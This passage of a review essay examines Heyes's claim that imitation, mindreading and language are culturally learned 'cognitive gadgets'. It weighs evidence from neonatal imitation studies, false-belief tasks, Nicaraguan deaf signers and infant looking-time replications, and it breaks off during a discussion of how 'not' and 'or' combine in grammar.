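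Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, reanalysed the raw data and reached the opposite conclusion, reporting significant imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. They also listed 11 features of the experiment that they believed had biased it against finding imitation. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) describes the 2018 analysis as statistically liberal. It also reports that babies' scores on the newborn tests did not predict their later social behaviour, although they should have if newborn imitation were the foundation of social understanding.

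A weak but real effect could fail a test that requires a gesture to beat every comparison. But tongue protrusion alone would be little evidence of a general ability, because babies may do it for other reasons. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* reviews two of them. An approaching tongue might resemble a nipple and trigger a sucking reflex, although Meltzoff and Moore once observed delayed responses, which a reflex would not produce. Or babies may use their mouths to explore whatever interests them. Exploration could also happen after a delay, and it fits an experiment in which newborns also stuck out their tongues in response to bright lights and music.

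Interest alone cannot easily explain why babies would selectively copy several different gestures. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* reports such copying in babies no more than three days old. They stuck out their tongues more only when the experimenter did, and tilted their heads and looked up more only when the experimenter did. They also copied finger movements. If other laboratories consistently reproduce this pattern, it will be strong evidence against Heyes's theory.

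Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, babies made a gesture more often after seeing it than in the comparison condition, by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But only six of the 16 research groups consistently found imitation. Earlier reviewers had suggested 13 differences in method, such as the baby's posture or the length of the demonstration, but none of them explained why results varied. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies with negative results often went unpublished.

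Davis and colleagues accept that the successful laboratories might share some important technique that nobody has recorded. Alternatively, flexible choices about analysis and publication may have produced the positive average. Both camps have a stake in the answer, since several researchers worked on both the meta-analysis and the 2016 experiment, and leading proponents of newborn imitation wrote the reanalysis. Still, it is hard to reconcile results that depend on the laboratory with a robust ability that all healthy newborns share, and the evidence on balance is against such an ability.

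The failure to find imitation in newborns removes the best evidence for an inherited matching device, but does not by itself show that children learn to imitate. The ability could mature without learning in the months after birth, as teeth do. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first emerge at around six to eight months, by which time both learning and maturation could have contributed. Researchers therefore need evidence about how experience affects imitation to decide between the two explanations.

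### Retraining the imitator

If experience builds the links between sight and movement, new experience should be able to change them. Heyes cites experiments, many by Caroline Catmur and colleagues, in which training strengthened, abolished or reversed people's tendency to imitate and the corresponding mirror responses in their brains. In a reversed response, for example, seeing someone's index finger move prepares the observer's little finger to move.

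*Influence of Action-Effect Associations Acquired by Ideomotor Learning on Imitation* describes two experiments that used this kind of pairing. In one condition, people lifted a finger and saw the same finger lift on another hand. In the other, they lifted the little finger and saw an index finger lift, or the reverse. People imitated finger movements better after the matching pairs than after the mismatched ones.

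The paper presents its results as support for ideomotor theory, which holds that people store an action together with its perceived effects and use the same representation to act and to perceive. Like Heyes's theory, ideomotor theory holds that people solve the correspondence problem through experience. The finger experiments therefore support learning accounts in general, but do not show that Heyes's is the right one.

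Adults normally imitate robots less than they imitate people, which could suggest an inherited mechanism tuned to human bodies. Clare Press and colleagues briefly trained people by having them make a movement while they saw a robot make a similar one. Heyes reports that afterwards they imitated the robot as much as they imitated another person. The usual preference for human models could therefore come from a lifetime of moving alongside other people.

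Defenders of an inherited mechanism can reply that training only modifies or overrides an ability that adults already have. Heyes answers that her theory predicted that mismatched experience would reverse imitation. Her argument is strongest against a fixed mechanism that responds only to true matches. An inherited mechanism that experience can recalibrate would fit the same results, but its defenders would have to explain what it adds to general learning.

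### What fails to transfer

If people imitate by using learned links to particular movements, they should be unable to imitate movements for which they lack those links. Geoffrey Bird and Heyes examined this with sequences of key presses. People who had watched someone else perform a complex sequence could reproduce it when their fingers rested on the same keys as that person's had, but not when their hands were crossed so that the right hand worked the left-hand keys. Heyes reports that they also failed when they had to press the keys with their thumbs.

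Someone who had learned the order of the keys should have been able to press them with any finger. The failures suggest that the observers had learned a sequence of finger movements, as Heyes's model predicts. They are weaker evidence against Meltzoff and Moore's theory than against an account in which people store an abstract plan, because a code that describes relations between body parts might also distinguish a finger from a thumb.

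*What's Special about Human Imitation?* argues that if the same general processes underlie all imitation, a learner who is good at one imitation task should be good at the rest. It compares human imitation with that of enculturated apes (apes raised in close contact with people), and reports that success in one kind of imitation did not lead to success in others. Heyes can answer that general processes build separate links for separate movements, so a learner with rich experience of hand movements may still be poor at copying facial movements. This answer would not work for two tasks that involve the same sights, movements and amount of practice. If learners succeeded at one of those tasks but not the other, Heyes's model would be incomplete.

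### Do children get enough matching experience?

The model works only if children encounter enough matching pairs in ordinary life, and the primatologist Andrew Whiten doubts that they do. In his commentary on Heyes's précis, he grants that caregivers sometimes imitate babies' facial expressions but asks whether they routinely copy toddlers' arm and body movements. Parents spend most of their time cooking, changing nappies and doing other things that match nothing the child is doing. Whiten argues that a child would need a signal to pick out the rare matches, and he knows of none.

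We can use invented numbers to test how far this objection goes. Suppose a toddler likes to pat her head. For 100 of her pats, an observer notes whether a parent pats his own head within the next few seconds. The observer also notes whether the parent pats his head during 100 intervals in which the toddler did not pat hers.

| Invented example | Parent pats his head | Parent does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
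| After the toddler pats her head | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| In other intervals | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The parent's pat follows 20% of the toddler's pats and occurs in 5% of the other intervals. The contingency, or difference between the two rates, is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The Rescorla–Wagner rule turns this difference into an association. The general situation is present in every interval, and on its own it comes to support an expectation of 0.05. The situation and the toddler's pat together come to support an expectation of 0.20, so the pat itself contributes 0.15. (This assumes that she learns equally fast from matches and from their absence.)

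The child can therefore learn to link patting her head with seeing her parents pat theirs, even if they do so after only one in five of her pats and give no special signal. She doesn't learn to link patting with stirring a pot, because her parents are about as likely to stir a pot after a pat as at any other time, so the contingency is close to zero. The model can therefore work even if, as Whiten observed, most parental behaviour doesn't match what the child is doing. His doubt about how often parents copy body movements remains, because if her parents patted their heads in only 5% of the intervals after her pats, the same rate as at other times, the contingency would be zero.

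To imitate, the child must also use the link in the other direction, from the sight of a pat to her own movement. In the invented record, the toddler had just patted her head in 20 of the 25 intervals in which her parent did so (80%), but in only 80 of the other 175 (46%). The sight of a pat therefore carries information about her own movement, although the figures depend on how many other intervals the observer samples. Whiten also points out a difficulty with timing. An imitator acts after the model, and animals usually learn to predict a later event from an earlier one more easily than the reverse, but a child who is being copied moves first and sees the movement second. Heyes assumes that the resulting links work in both directions. Mirrors and synchronous games reduce the difficulty by presenting sight and movement together.

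Whiten also asks how the boy in Heyes's example could have learned to clasp his hands behind his back, since his parents had surely not often copied him doing it. Heyes replies that the boy needs links only for the component movements, which he can combine in new ways. This answer is reasonable if researchers specify the components in advance. If they can divide any successful imitation into whatever units a child already knows, no observation could count against the model. Whiten's animal cases raise the same issue. Chimpanzees and orangutans have copied a human who touched the back of their head, and birds have copied another bird's choice of foot or beak, all without an obvious history of being copied.

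Recordings from homes could do much to settle the matter. Researchers would need to film children before they can imitate a given movement, and count how often they make it, how often they see a matching movement within a few seconds, and how often they see that movement at other times. They would also need to record mirror use and synchronous games, since these can let a child see a movement while making it, even if parents never copy it. Heyes's model predicts that each child will first imitate the movements with the strongest contingencies, after allowing for how difficult the movements are and how often the child has seen them. If children readily copied simple facial or bodily movements for which none of the four sources had supplied any contingency, the model would be wrong or seriously incomplete. Heyes agrees that more information about everyday experience would be valuable.

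### The ability to imitate and the wish to do so

Heyes's model explains how people become able to imitate, but not why they choose to do so on a particular occasion. A matching vertical association enables a person to copy a movement but does not compel them to. For example, most adults do not scratch their noses whenever they see someone else do it.

The difference matters for overimitation, documented in more than 50 published reports, in which children copy steps that make no difference to the result, such as tapping a box before opening it. Heyes sees overimitation mainly as a question about motivation, and thinks children may copy useless steps because adults have rewarded them for copying. Scott-Phillips (2022) offers a different explanation in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*. Children reliably treat such steps as useful only when the adult performs them in a communicative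 way, for example after making eye contact. They assume that someone who is deliberately showing them something has a reason, so they conclude that the tapping matters.

Experimenters could separate the two explanations by varying a child's history of reward independently of whether the adult is communicating. A child who copies because of past rewards should keep copying an adult who ignores her, if adults have rewarded her in that situation too. Either explanation could be right whether the ability to copy is inherited or learned. Whiten adds that most overimitation does not depend on copying body movements faithfully, since a child can tap a box without holding her arm as the adult did. In one study that did use hand gestures with no practical effect, children tended to copy the gestures, while bonobos ignored them. The bonobos may have been unable to copy the gestures, unwilling to, or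 both.

The effects of attention can also look like a reasoned choice. After watching a model switch on a light with her head, infants and captive chimpanzees are more likely to do the same if the model's hands were free than if they were occupied. The philosophers Charles Rathkopf and Daniel Dennett suggest that the chimpanzees are somewhat sensitive to the model's reasons, since someone who uses her head when her hands are free may have a good reason to. Heyes prefers a simpler explanation, based on experiments in which wrapping up the model's hands distracted infants from the head movement.

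The most recent test of the model is hard to interpret because ability and performance can differ. In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation* (2026), some four-month-old infants spent time each day with a toy mirror that let them see their own facial movements. After two weeks, these infants showed more activity than a control group in the brain's sensory and movement areas while watching other people's faces, but they did not copy the faces any more than the control group did.

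The change in brain activity supports Heyes's claim that a mirror can help link the sight of a facial movement to the infant's own movement. But the infants' copying did not change, so the experiment did not show that this link produces imitation. The infants may have needed more practice, or they may have formed the link but had no inclination to use it. Both explanations are plausible at four months, but Heyes's supporters cannot attribute every failure to imitate to a lack of motivation. A better test would be to reward infants for copying and check whether those with mirror experience learn to copy faster. Twin studies are ambiguous in the same way, because genes could influence imitation through attention or motivation without specifying how sights match movements.

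### A product of culture or its starting point?

The psychologist Lindsey Powell accepts much of Heyes's evidence that people learn to imitate, but doubts that imitation is a cognitive gadget. In her commentary on Heyes's précis, she argues that ordinary sociability could supply both the paired experience and the rewards. Parents copy their babies because copying is normal in friendly interaction, and people respond warmly to those who copy them. On this view, children would learn to imitate through social interaction even if cultural selection had never favored a way of imitating because it helped to pass on culture.

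Powell cites evidence that people like those who imitate them, and that infants prefer imitators before they use imitation to learn from others. Heyes objects that many of the experiments did not separate the effect of being imitated from the effect of getting any prompt response. In her own work with Catmur, prompt responses made people feel warmer towards others, and imitation had no additional effect. Powell maintains that most of the relevant experiments controlled for this. The disagreement matters because an inherited liking for imitation would help explain why matching experience is common in every generation, without any need for cultural selection.

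The training experiments cannot show whether Heyes or Powell is right, since both expect experience to shape imitation. Heyes and Powell disagree about what happens when a culture breaks down. Heyes thinks that war or an epidemic could destroy a cognitive gadget by destroying the practices that sustain it. Powell expects imitation to reappear wherever sociable adults raise children, and thinks it may be a starting point from which groups could accumulate culture and build true gadgets such as reading.

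Nobody could run that experiment, but comparisons between communities could provide similar evidence. If children became equally good at copying faces and bodies regardless of local games, dances and access to mirrors, that would support Powell's view. If the movements they could copy varied closely with these conditions, that would strengthen the case for cultural inheritance, but not yet for cultural selection.

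## How children may learn to read minds from other people

Children may learn to imitate by linking the sight of a movement with making it, but they can't learn about beliefs this way because beliefs can't be seen. Heyes proposes that children learn about them from people who already understand them. Parents and others talk about what people think, want and remember, and children pick up these concepts and some generalisations about how they fit together. Heyes counts mindreading as a form of cultural learning because she thinks it is probably what makes human teaching special. A teacher who can work out what a pupil doesn't know can help more effectively.

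### The false-belief task

Much of the evidence comes from one test. A child watches Sally put a cookie in a drawer and leave the room. While Sally is away, someone moves the cookie to a desk. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who answers "in the drawer" has predicted Sally's behaviour from a belief the child knows to be false. If the cookie had stayed in the drawer, the child could have answered correctly just by saying where it was.

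Most children pass false-belief tasks by the age of four or five. Younger children usually name an object's real location instead of the place where someone else wrongly believes it to be. Some laboratories reported success at three, or found ways to make the task easier, so *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies, and found that performance improved with age across different versions of the task. *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) lists factors that help explain why some children pass earlier than others, including birth order, how their mothers talk to them, self-control and especially language. Researchers have since given versions of the task to apes and to language models.

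### Four explanations

According to the innate-module account, humans inherit a mechanism for ascribing beliefs, and three-year-olds already have it but fail the false-belief task because the task also demands language, memory and self-control. In simulation theory, a child uses her own mind as a model by imagining herself in Sally's place and noticing what she would think. In theory-theory, the child works more like a scientist, inventing hypotheses about hidden mental states and checking them against what people do. Heyes proposes instead that experts teach the child, mostly through conversation.

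The accounts differ most clearly about an adult who has lived among people for decades but has rarely encountered talk about beliefs.

| Account | Where the understanding comes from | Prediction for this adult |
|---|---|---|
| Innate module | Genes, with experience as a trigger | Understands false beliefs, unless the trigger is language |
| Simulation theory | Introspection and imagination | Understands them, after decades of practice |
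| Theory-theory | Hypotheses tested on observed behaviour | Understands them, after decades of evidence |
| Cultural inheritance | Other people's talk about minds | Has difficulty with them |

### The comparison with reading print

Heyes developed her account with the neuroscientist Chris Frith. In *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, they point out that reading minds and reading print have much in common. Three of the shared features matter most, because researchers had treated them as signs that mindreading is innate.

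Mindreading shares three features with reading, which is learned, so none of these features proves that an ability is innate. Certain brain areas specialise in thinking about other people's thoughts, and skilled readers have an area specialised for written words. Autism, which often affects mindreading, and dyslexia, which affects reading, are both partly heritable. Mindreading and scripts both vary between cultures around a common core.

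This argument removes support for a mindreading instinct, but it doesn't show that mindreading is a gadget, because an innate ability could also have all three features. In *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019) interpret Heyes as arguing that mindreading must be taught because it resembles reading in so many ways. That inference would be weak, since similar abilities can have different origins. Support for the gadget view has to come from evidence about how children learn.

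Critics also point out that few human cultures have been literate, whereas people in all cultures read minds. BSPS's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* takes this as a sign that evolved expectations about other people make mental states easier to infer, and proposes that these expectations, cultural learning and technology reinforced one another. Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, also reject the comparison between mindreading and reading, which they say relies on mindreading being as culturally diverse as reading.

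Heyes accepts that mindreading may be universal, but only in the sense that every society has some way of predicting, explaining and regulating behaviour. She thinks some of these ways may differ as much as writing systems descended from Mesopotamian writing differ from those descended from Chinese writing. Universality alone does not show that mindreading is innate, because every known society also cooks, and people have to learn recipes. Establishing differences as large as Heyes suggests would take much more evidence than establishing differences in the age at which children pass a mindreading test.

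### Is there a code to learn?

A child learning to read can learn which sounds go with which letters. Apperly (2019), in *How is mindreading really like reading?*, objects that mindreading has no such code. People can work out what someone absent, dead or fictional would think, with no face or gesture to decode. No one has managed to write down rules linking mental states to one another and to behaviour, except for platitudes such as "people do what they think will get them what they want". Computer models can infer beliefs from actions when a researcher limits the possible beliefs in advance, but Apperly doubts that they will extend to realistic situations.

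Apperly prefers to compare mindreading with understanding a text. Someone who reads that a woman looked at the sky and went back for her umbrella concludes that she expected rain, even though the text doesn't mention rain. To do this, readers have to pick out the relevant background knowledge from everything they know. Mindreaders have the same difficulty, and Apperly thinks they overcome it through a long social apprenticeship.

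Heyes largely accepts this. She still thinks that cultural inheritance, at least in Western societies, consists mostly of mental-state concepts, but she does not dispute that learning to spot relevant information matters even more. Her reply keeps culture central but somewhat weakens the theory, because the ability to spot relevant information is much harder to specify than letter-sound rules, and so harder to treat as a variant that cultural selection could act on.

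The false-belief task measures little of people's skill at mindreading. In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated on whether people have mindreading concepts and neglected how well they use them. Adults' scores vary widely on tests closer to everyday life. In one, viewers watch a film of four people spending an evening together and answer multiple-choice questions about what the characters think and feel. Typical adults scored between 40% and 93%.

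Heyes uses these scores to answer Roige and Carruthers, who say that children must work hard to learn to read but learn to read minds easily. She suspects that mindreading seems easy because children enjoy the conversations in which they learn it, and because nobody routinely measures how good they become. The scores show that many adults are far from expert at mindreading, but they don't explain why, since inherited abilities vary too.

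### Deaf signers in Nicaragua

A test close to the one in the table became possible in Nicaragua. The first pupils at a school for deaf children, which opened there in the 1970s, arrived with no shared language. They created a simple sign system, and younger children who joined in the 1980s and 1990s developed it into a full language. The version the first pupils learned as children had very few signs for mental states.

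In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) compared members of this first cohort with members of a second cohort about ten years younger. The participants described short videos designed to prompt talk about mental states. They also completed a picture story, described in Scientific American, in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves it. Participants chose an ending in which the returning boy looks either under the bed or in the new place.

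According to Tager-Flusberg, only people who used mental-state signs such as "think" and "know" passed, and all of them belonged to the younger cohort. When the researchers returned two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs through contact with the younger ones, and they now passed too.

The older cohort failed at first despite having had ten more years to examine their own minds and watch other people. If either introspection or testing hypotheses against behaviour were enough on its own, they should have done at least as well as the younger signers. Both processes may still contribute, but they were not sufficient in these adults.

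The first comparison is weak because the older signers had a poorer language in general, not just fewer signs for thinking. The second visit gives stronger evidence, since the same adults improved when their language did, at an age when maturation is an unlikely explanation. But the groups were small, and nobody assigned people at random to learn the new signs. Tager-Flusberg adds that one cannot tell from the study which aspect of language made the difference. It might be vocabulary, conversation itself, or the grammar of sentences such as "Sally thinks that the cookie is in the drawer", which can be true even when the part after "that" is false.

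Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied people with even less access to language. Homesigners are deaf people who have acquired neither a spoken nor a sign language and communicate with hearing relatives through their own gestures. The four Nicaraguan homesigners in the study had an average age of 31.5 and about half a year of schooling. They were compared with six first-cohort signers and with up to eight hearing Spanish speakers who also had almost no schooling.

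The homesigners did as well as the others at judging what another person could see and how an object looked from that person's position. They also matched them on a false-photograph task, which requires people to recall an earlier scene that no longer matches what is in front of them. But they did not succeed on false-belief tasks, even though these required very little language. This suggests that they could keep an outdated picture of the world in mind but had trouble with an outdated belief. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in Peru, where 34 of 35 deaf young people passed the photograph task, whatever their experience of language.

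Language may not be the whole explanation. The hearing Spanish speakers outperformed the homesigners, but some of them also failed the false-belief tasks, despite having heard Spanish all their lives. Schooling or familiarity with tests probably matters too. The older, first-cohort Nicaraguan signers also had some grasp of other people's points of view. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* reports that when they told stories, they represented as many characters' perspectives as second-cohort signers did and switched easily between them.

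Morin (2019), in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, finds it unsurprising that practice with language improves performance on verbal tasks. This is a reasonable worry about the standard task, but it explains less of the evidence from deaf people, much of which comes from picture tests. Woolfe, Want and Siegal, in *Signposts to Development*, tested deaf children with pictures of thoughts in two studies, of 100 and 39 participants. Children who learned to sign late because their parents were hearing did worse than children who signed from birth with deaf parents, even after the researchers controlled for grammar, spatial ability and executive function. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* also concludes, from other work with deaf children, that they need language to develop false belief reasoning, not just to follow the instructions.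 Brain scans of deaf children with delayed access to sign language also show a less selective response to stories about mental states.

The advantage of early language is less clear for more advanced mindreading. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their scores on tests of sarcasm and other subtle uses of language. But few of them were native signers, and the tests were probably in writing, which could have hidden an effect.

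### Talk at home, in training and in Samoa

Some hearing children hear more talk about minds than others. *Mothers' cognitive references to 2-year-olds predict theory of mind* followed 105 children from the age of two. Those whose mothers had talked more about thinking and knowing did better on false-belief tasks at six. Among the 77 children still taking part at ten, they also did better on stories that required them to explain what characters meant. The link held after the researchers allowed for the children's language and false-belief understanding at three, but genes shared by mothers and children could still explain it.

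In a 2003 training study, Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello tested whether conversation helps children understand false beliefs. They worked with 138 German three-year-olds who did not yet understand them. Some children handled deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower, while an adult discussed what the children had first thought the object was and what they now knew. This group improved most. Children who discussed the objects without mental-state verbs also improved, and so did children who heard sentences with "think" and "know" but saw nothing deceptive. Children who saw the deceptive objects with almost no talk did not improve.

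Talk therefore helped children in a way that being fooled without discussion did not. But the children were close to the age at which most pass the test anyway, so the training may have sped up an understanding that was already developing. Talk without mental-state verbs also helped, which suggests that children learn something from comparing points of view even when nobody mentions beliefs.

Communities differ in how freely people discuss minds. In Samoa and some other Pacific societies, adults often say that nobody can know what another person is thinking. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble tested more than 300 Samoan children and reported in 2013 that most did not pass a false-belief task until about age eight. Around a third of those aged ten to thirteen still failed. Heyes cites this as evidence that mindreading depends on conversation.

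The evidence is less secure than it looks. In 2005 Tara Callaghan and colleagues tested children in Canada, India, Peru, Thailand and Samoa, and found that most passed a false-belief test at around five in each place. In a 2015 follow-up, Mayer and Träuble themselves questioned whether the standard tests suited Samoan children, and tried a version based on commands. A child used to adults telling her what to do may find it odd when an adult asks her a question he already knows the answer to, so a wrong answer might reflect the situation more than her understanding of belief. To show that local talk makes the difference, researchers would need to record how much talk about minds each child hears and use a task that children find equally natural in every community.

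### Conversation before mindreading

Heyes's account seems circular. According to an influential view derived from the philosopher Paul Grice, communicating means recognising what a speaker intends. If so, children would have to read minds before anyone could teach them to do so by talking.

Heyes answers that Grice was reconstructing what makes communication rational, not describing the mental processes people go through. She also adopts the philosopher Richard Moore's argument that communication can start with only some grasp of what people are trying to do and some record of what they have seen. This fits well with the homesigners, who communicated with their families and could tell what others saw, yet did not pass false-belief tasks.

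Nichols and colleagues think Heyes leaves out too much of what happens before conversation, including joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to something together. They also criticise her for reducing social interaction to stimuli and responses inside one individual. A child who shares attention may already have some sense that the other person has a point of view. If so, talk would refine an understanding of minds the child already had. Heyes could accept much of this about how children understand seeing and wanting, and still maintain that they get the concept of belief from other people.

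### What infants and apes expect

The most serious evidence against Heyes comes from tests that require no talking. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-old infants a woman hiding a toy in one of two boxes. In one version, the toy moved to the other box while she wasn't looking. The infants then looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they expected her to act on her false belief. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in advance at where a misinformed person would search. In a 2016 experiment by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues, apes did something similar while watching films of a person looking for someone in an ape costume.

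Psychologists call such abilities implicit mindreading and interpret them in three ways. On the continuity interpretation, infants already use the mechanism adults use to reason about beliefs. This would refute Heyes's account, because infants would have the mechanism before conversation could teach it, and apes would have it without any conversation.

Apperly and Stephen Butterfill developed the two-systems interpretation, which adds a fast, limited system to the slower one that handles explicit reasoning. The fast system might register where Sally last encountered the cookie and predict that she will go there, but be unable to represent that she mistakes a sponge for a rock. Heyes can accept the fast system as long as the explicit one is culturally inherited.

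She prefers the third interpretation, which she calls submentalizing. On this view, general processes of attention and memory respond to colours, shapes and movements, and the results only look like mindreading. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had similarly suggested that the infants in the 2005 experiment might have remembered which woman, toy and box they last saw together, and looked longer at a new combination.

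Heyes cites two findings against continuity, both suggesting that implicit and explicit mindreading use separate mechanisms. When adults do a second demanding task at the same time, their explicit mindreading suffers but their implicit mindreading does not. Some people with autism show the reverse of the infants' pattern, passing explicit tests without making the usual anticipatory looks. The second finding, however, depends on eye-movement tests that have since proved unreliable.

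Morin, who had supported the infant research, writes that Heyes's critique changed his mind and that later disputes over replication strengthen her doubts. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four influential anticipatory-looking tasks with the original materials. Only one reproduced the original result, and it no longer did so once they removed features that allowed a simpler explanation. People's scores on the tasks were also unrelated, though they should be related if the tasks all measure one ability.

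In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two researchers from the 2007 experiment, repeated it with 160 two-year-olds at two laboratories. Only about half of the children looked to the correct place, even when the person's beliefs made no difference to the answer. The test therefore failed to measure whether toddlers anticipate actions at all. This removes a major piece of evidence for early mindreading, but it doesn't show that toddlers can't do it. ManyBabies 2, an international collaboration of infant laboratories, designed a large study around the simpler difference between someone who knows where a target is and someone who doesn't. That comparison can show whether toddlers' looks reflect what another person knows, but not whether they understand false beliefs.

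The evidence from apes has held up better. In 2017 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues replaced the actors with moving shapes to test whether simple visual cues could explain where the apes looked, and concluded that they could not. Heyes rejected this test, having warned the team beforehand that their films lacked the controls she had proposed. In 2019 Kano and colleagues let some apes learn that a new kind of barrier blocked their view, and others that a similar-looking one was see-through. All the apes then watched an actor stand behind such a barrier as an object moved. Only those who had learned that the barrier was opaque looked in advance to where a misinformed actor would search.

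Since both groups watched the same film, its colours and movements cannot explain the difference. The apes apparently used their own experience to work out what the actor could see. This is hard to explain with the submentalizing interpretation, at least in its simplest form, but not with the two-systems one. The cultural account of explicit mindreading could therefore be right even if Heyes is wrong about apes.

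Morin notes that Heyes treats success on non-verbal tests as evidence of an entirely different capacity, so the tests that remain relevant to her theory are largely verbal. This protects the theory from counter-evidence unless its defenders say in advance what the implicit processes cannot do. If infants reliably passed a test that required more than those processes before they could follow any talk about beliefs, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Tager-Flusberg points out that nobody had given implicit tests to the older Nicaraguan signers, though she would expect the signers to pass. Parents' talk about minds also predicts where 2.5-year-olds look during a false-belief story, which suggests that implicit and explicit mindreading may be less separate than Heyes thinks.

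### Timing or content?

Morin compares mindreading to puberty, which implies that culture may affect only when mindreading develops. He adds that literacy is different, because nobody becomes literate without training. To answer him, Heyes must show that other people also influence what develops and in what order.

The most direct evidence concerns the order in which children come to understand different things about minds. Heyes cites a 2011 study in which Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues compared preschool children in Iran and Australia. Australian children typically understood that people can hold different opinions before they understood that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. Iranian children typically learned these in the opposite order. Speeding up or slowing down development as a whole would not reverse the order. But the result does not show that culture supplied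 the concepts, since children might inherit both and get more practice with whichever one their families emphasise.

The homesigners are stronger evidence for Heyes's claim, because adults who still fail false-belief tasks in their thirties seem more likely to have never learned the skill than to be developing late. But there were only four of them, and they lacked schooling and a signing community as well as a language. They also did well at judging what other people see. The evidence therefore supports Heyes's claim better for explicit reasoning about beliefs than for mindreading as a whole.

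### Learning to teach

*The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) extends the account from mind reading to teaching. In industrialised societies, three-year-olds teach other children mostly by demonstrating and giving short commands. By five or six, they explain more and adjust their teaching to what the learner knows, and these changes accompany a better understanding of false beliefs. Some psychologists regard this sequence as the natural development of an inherited ability to teach.

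Brandl and colleagues answer that it comes mainly from societies with extensive formal schooling. In many small-scale societies, adults teach by letting children handle tools, giving them commands and assigning them chores, and children later teach others the way they were taught. They propose that each child assembles an ability to teach from general learning, self-control, attention and mindreading, that the importance of each part depends on the culture, and that mindreading did not evolve for teaching.

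They predict that children who had never been taught would teach in only a rudimentary way, if at all. Depriving children of teaching to test this would be unethical. Differences between societies show that people learn styles of teaching, but even someone who believes in a teaching instinct could accept that. To show that culture also builds the underlying mechanism, researchers would have to find that children with different experiences of being taught differ in how they detect a learner's mistakes or track what the learner knows, not just in whether they explain or demonstrate.

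## Language in children and grammar in language models

Heyes thinks children learn about beliefs mainly through conversation, so her theory also needs to explain how they learn to talk. She writes about language as an outsider, and she expected it to be an instinct on which gadgets are built. After reading the research, she concluded that language is itself a gadget.

### Two accounts of grammar

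Chomsky argued from the poverty of the stimulus that what children hear cannot explain why they settle on much the same grammar by about age five. He concluded that they inherit constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. Pinker added that natural selection gradually built a language instinct.

Chomsky has since reduced the inherited core to one operation, Merge, which joins two items into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. For example, it joins "the" and "cat" to make "the cat", then joins "saw" to that unit to make "saw the cat". Gerrans points out that Merge, described this way, could combine any kind of representation. Chomsky's main subject is the structure of thought, and he can accept that people use general processes to turn thoughts into speech.

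The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater think that languages have adapted to children more than children have adapted to language. Each generation learns its language afresh, and forms that learners find hard tend to disappear. English speakers once said "holp" where they now say "helped", but they kept "went", which children hear every day. Over many generations, languages come to suit the abilities people already have, so children can acquire them through general sequence learning, the ability to pick up which things follow which.

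### Sequence learning and correction

If Christiansen and Chater are right, people who are good at learning sequences should also be good at learning grammar. Psychologists can test this with artificial grammars, which are hidden rules for arranging syllables or symbols. Heyes cites studies suggesting that people learn these by the same processes as real grammars. People with specific language impairment also have difficulties outside language, and mutations of FOXP2, sometimes called a language gene, disrupt sequence learning more generally. In computer simulations, a sequence learner with no built-in constraints specific to language processed complex sentences much as people do.

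These findings are good evidence that sequence learning contributes to language, but not that it is enough. Even a child with an inherited Universal Grammar would have to learn the words and word order of her own language, and she would do that badly if she were poor at learning sequences.

Heyes also cites evidence that adults often correct children's grammatical mistakes and that children use the corrections. Chomsky's argument, by contrast, usually assumes that children hear almost nothing about which sentences are wrong. But correction can only help with mistakes that children make. If a child never says "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", her parents can't correct it, yet children show some sensitivity to rules of this kind from about the age of three.

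Eva Jablonka and colleagues object that evolution has specialised the mouth, larynx and breathing muscles for speech, so it would be surprising if the mental system that controls them had stayed unbiased. Heyes agrees that the body is specialised for speech and that an adult's mind is biased towards language, but she thinks learning could have produced that bias.

Heyes considers the cultural theory much better supported than the genetic theory, yet writes that the divide "no longer appears to be resolvable by empirical means". One reason is Chomsky's distinction between competence (what people know about their language) and performance (how they use it). Defenders of the genetic theory can say that studies of sequence learning and correction concern only performance. Chomsky's theory has also changed radically since the 1950s, and each version still has supporters, so evidence against one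 version does not refute the others. Her pessimism is reasonable if the claim is about an inherited language of thought that need not show up in any particular behaviour. But researchers can still test the narrower claim that a general learner could not learn the right grammar from what children hear.

### Pasta or sushi

Gerrans gives "He said he did not order either pasta or sushi" as an example of the kind of sentence nativists rely on. English-speaking and Mandarin-speaking children interpret such sentences in the same way, which Chomskyan linguists take as evidence of a shared inheritance.

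In the sentence "He didn't order pasta or sushi", "not" and "or" could combine in two ways. If "not" applies to the whole phrase "pasta or sushi", he ordered neither. If it applies to each dish separately, he skipped at least one of them, though the speaker may not know which.

| What he ordered | "Neither" reading | "Not both" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | True |
| Pasta only | False | True |
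| Sushi only | False | True |
| Both | False | False |

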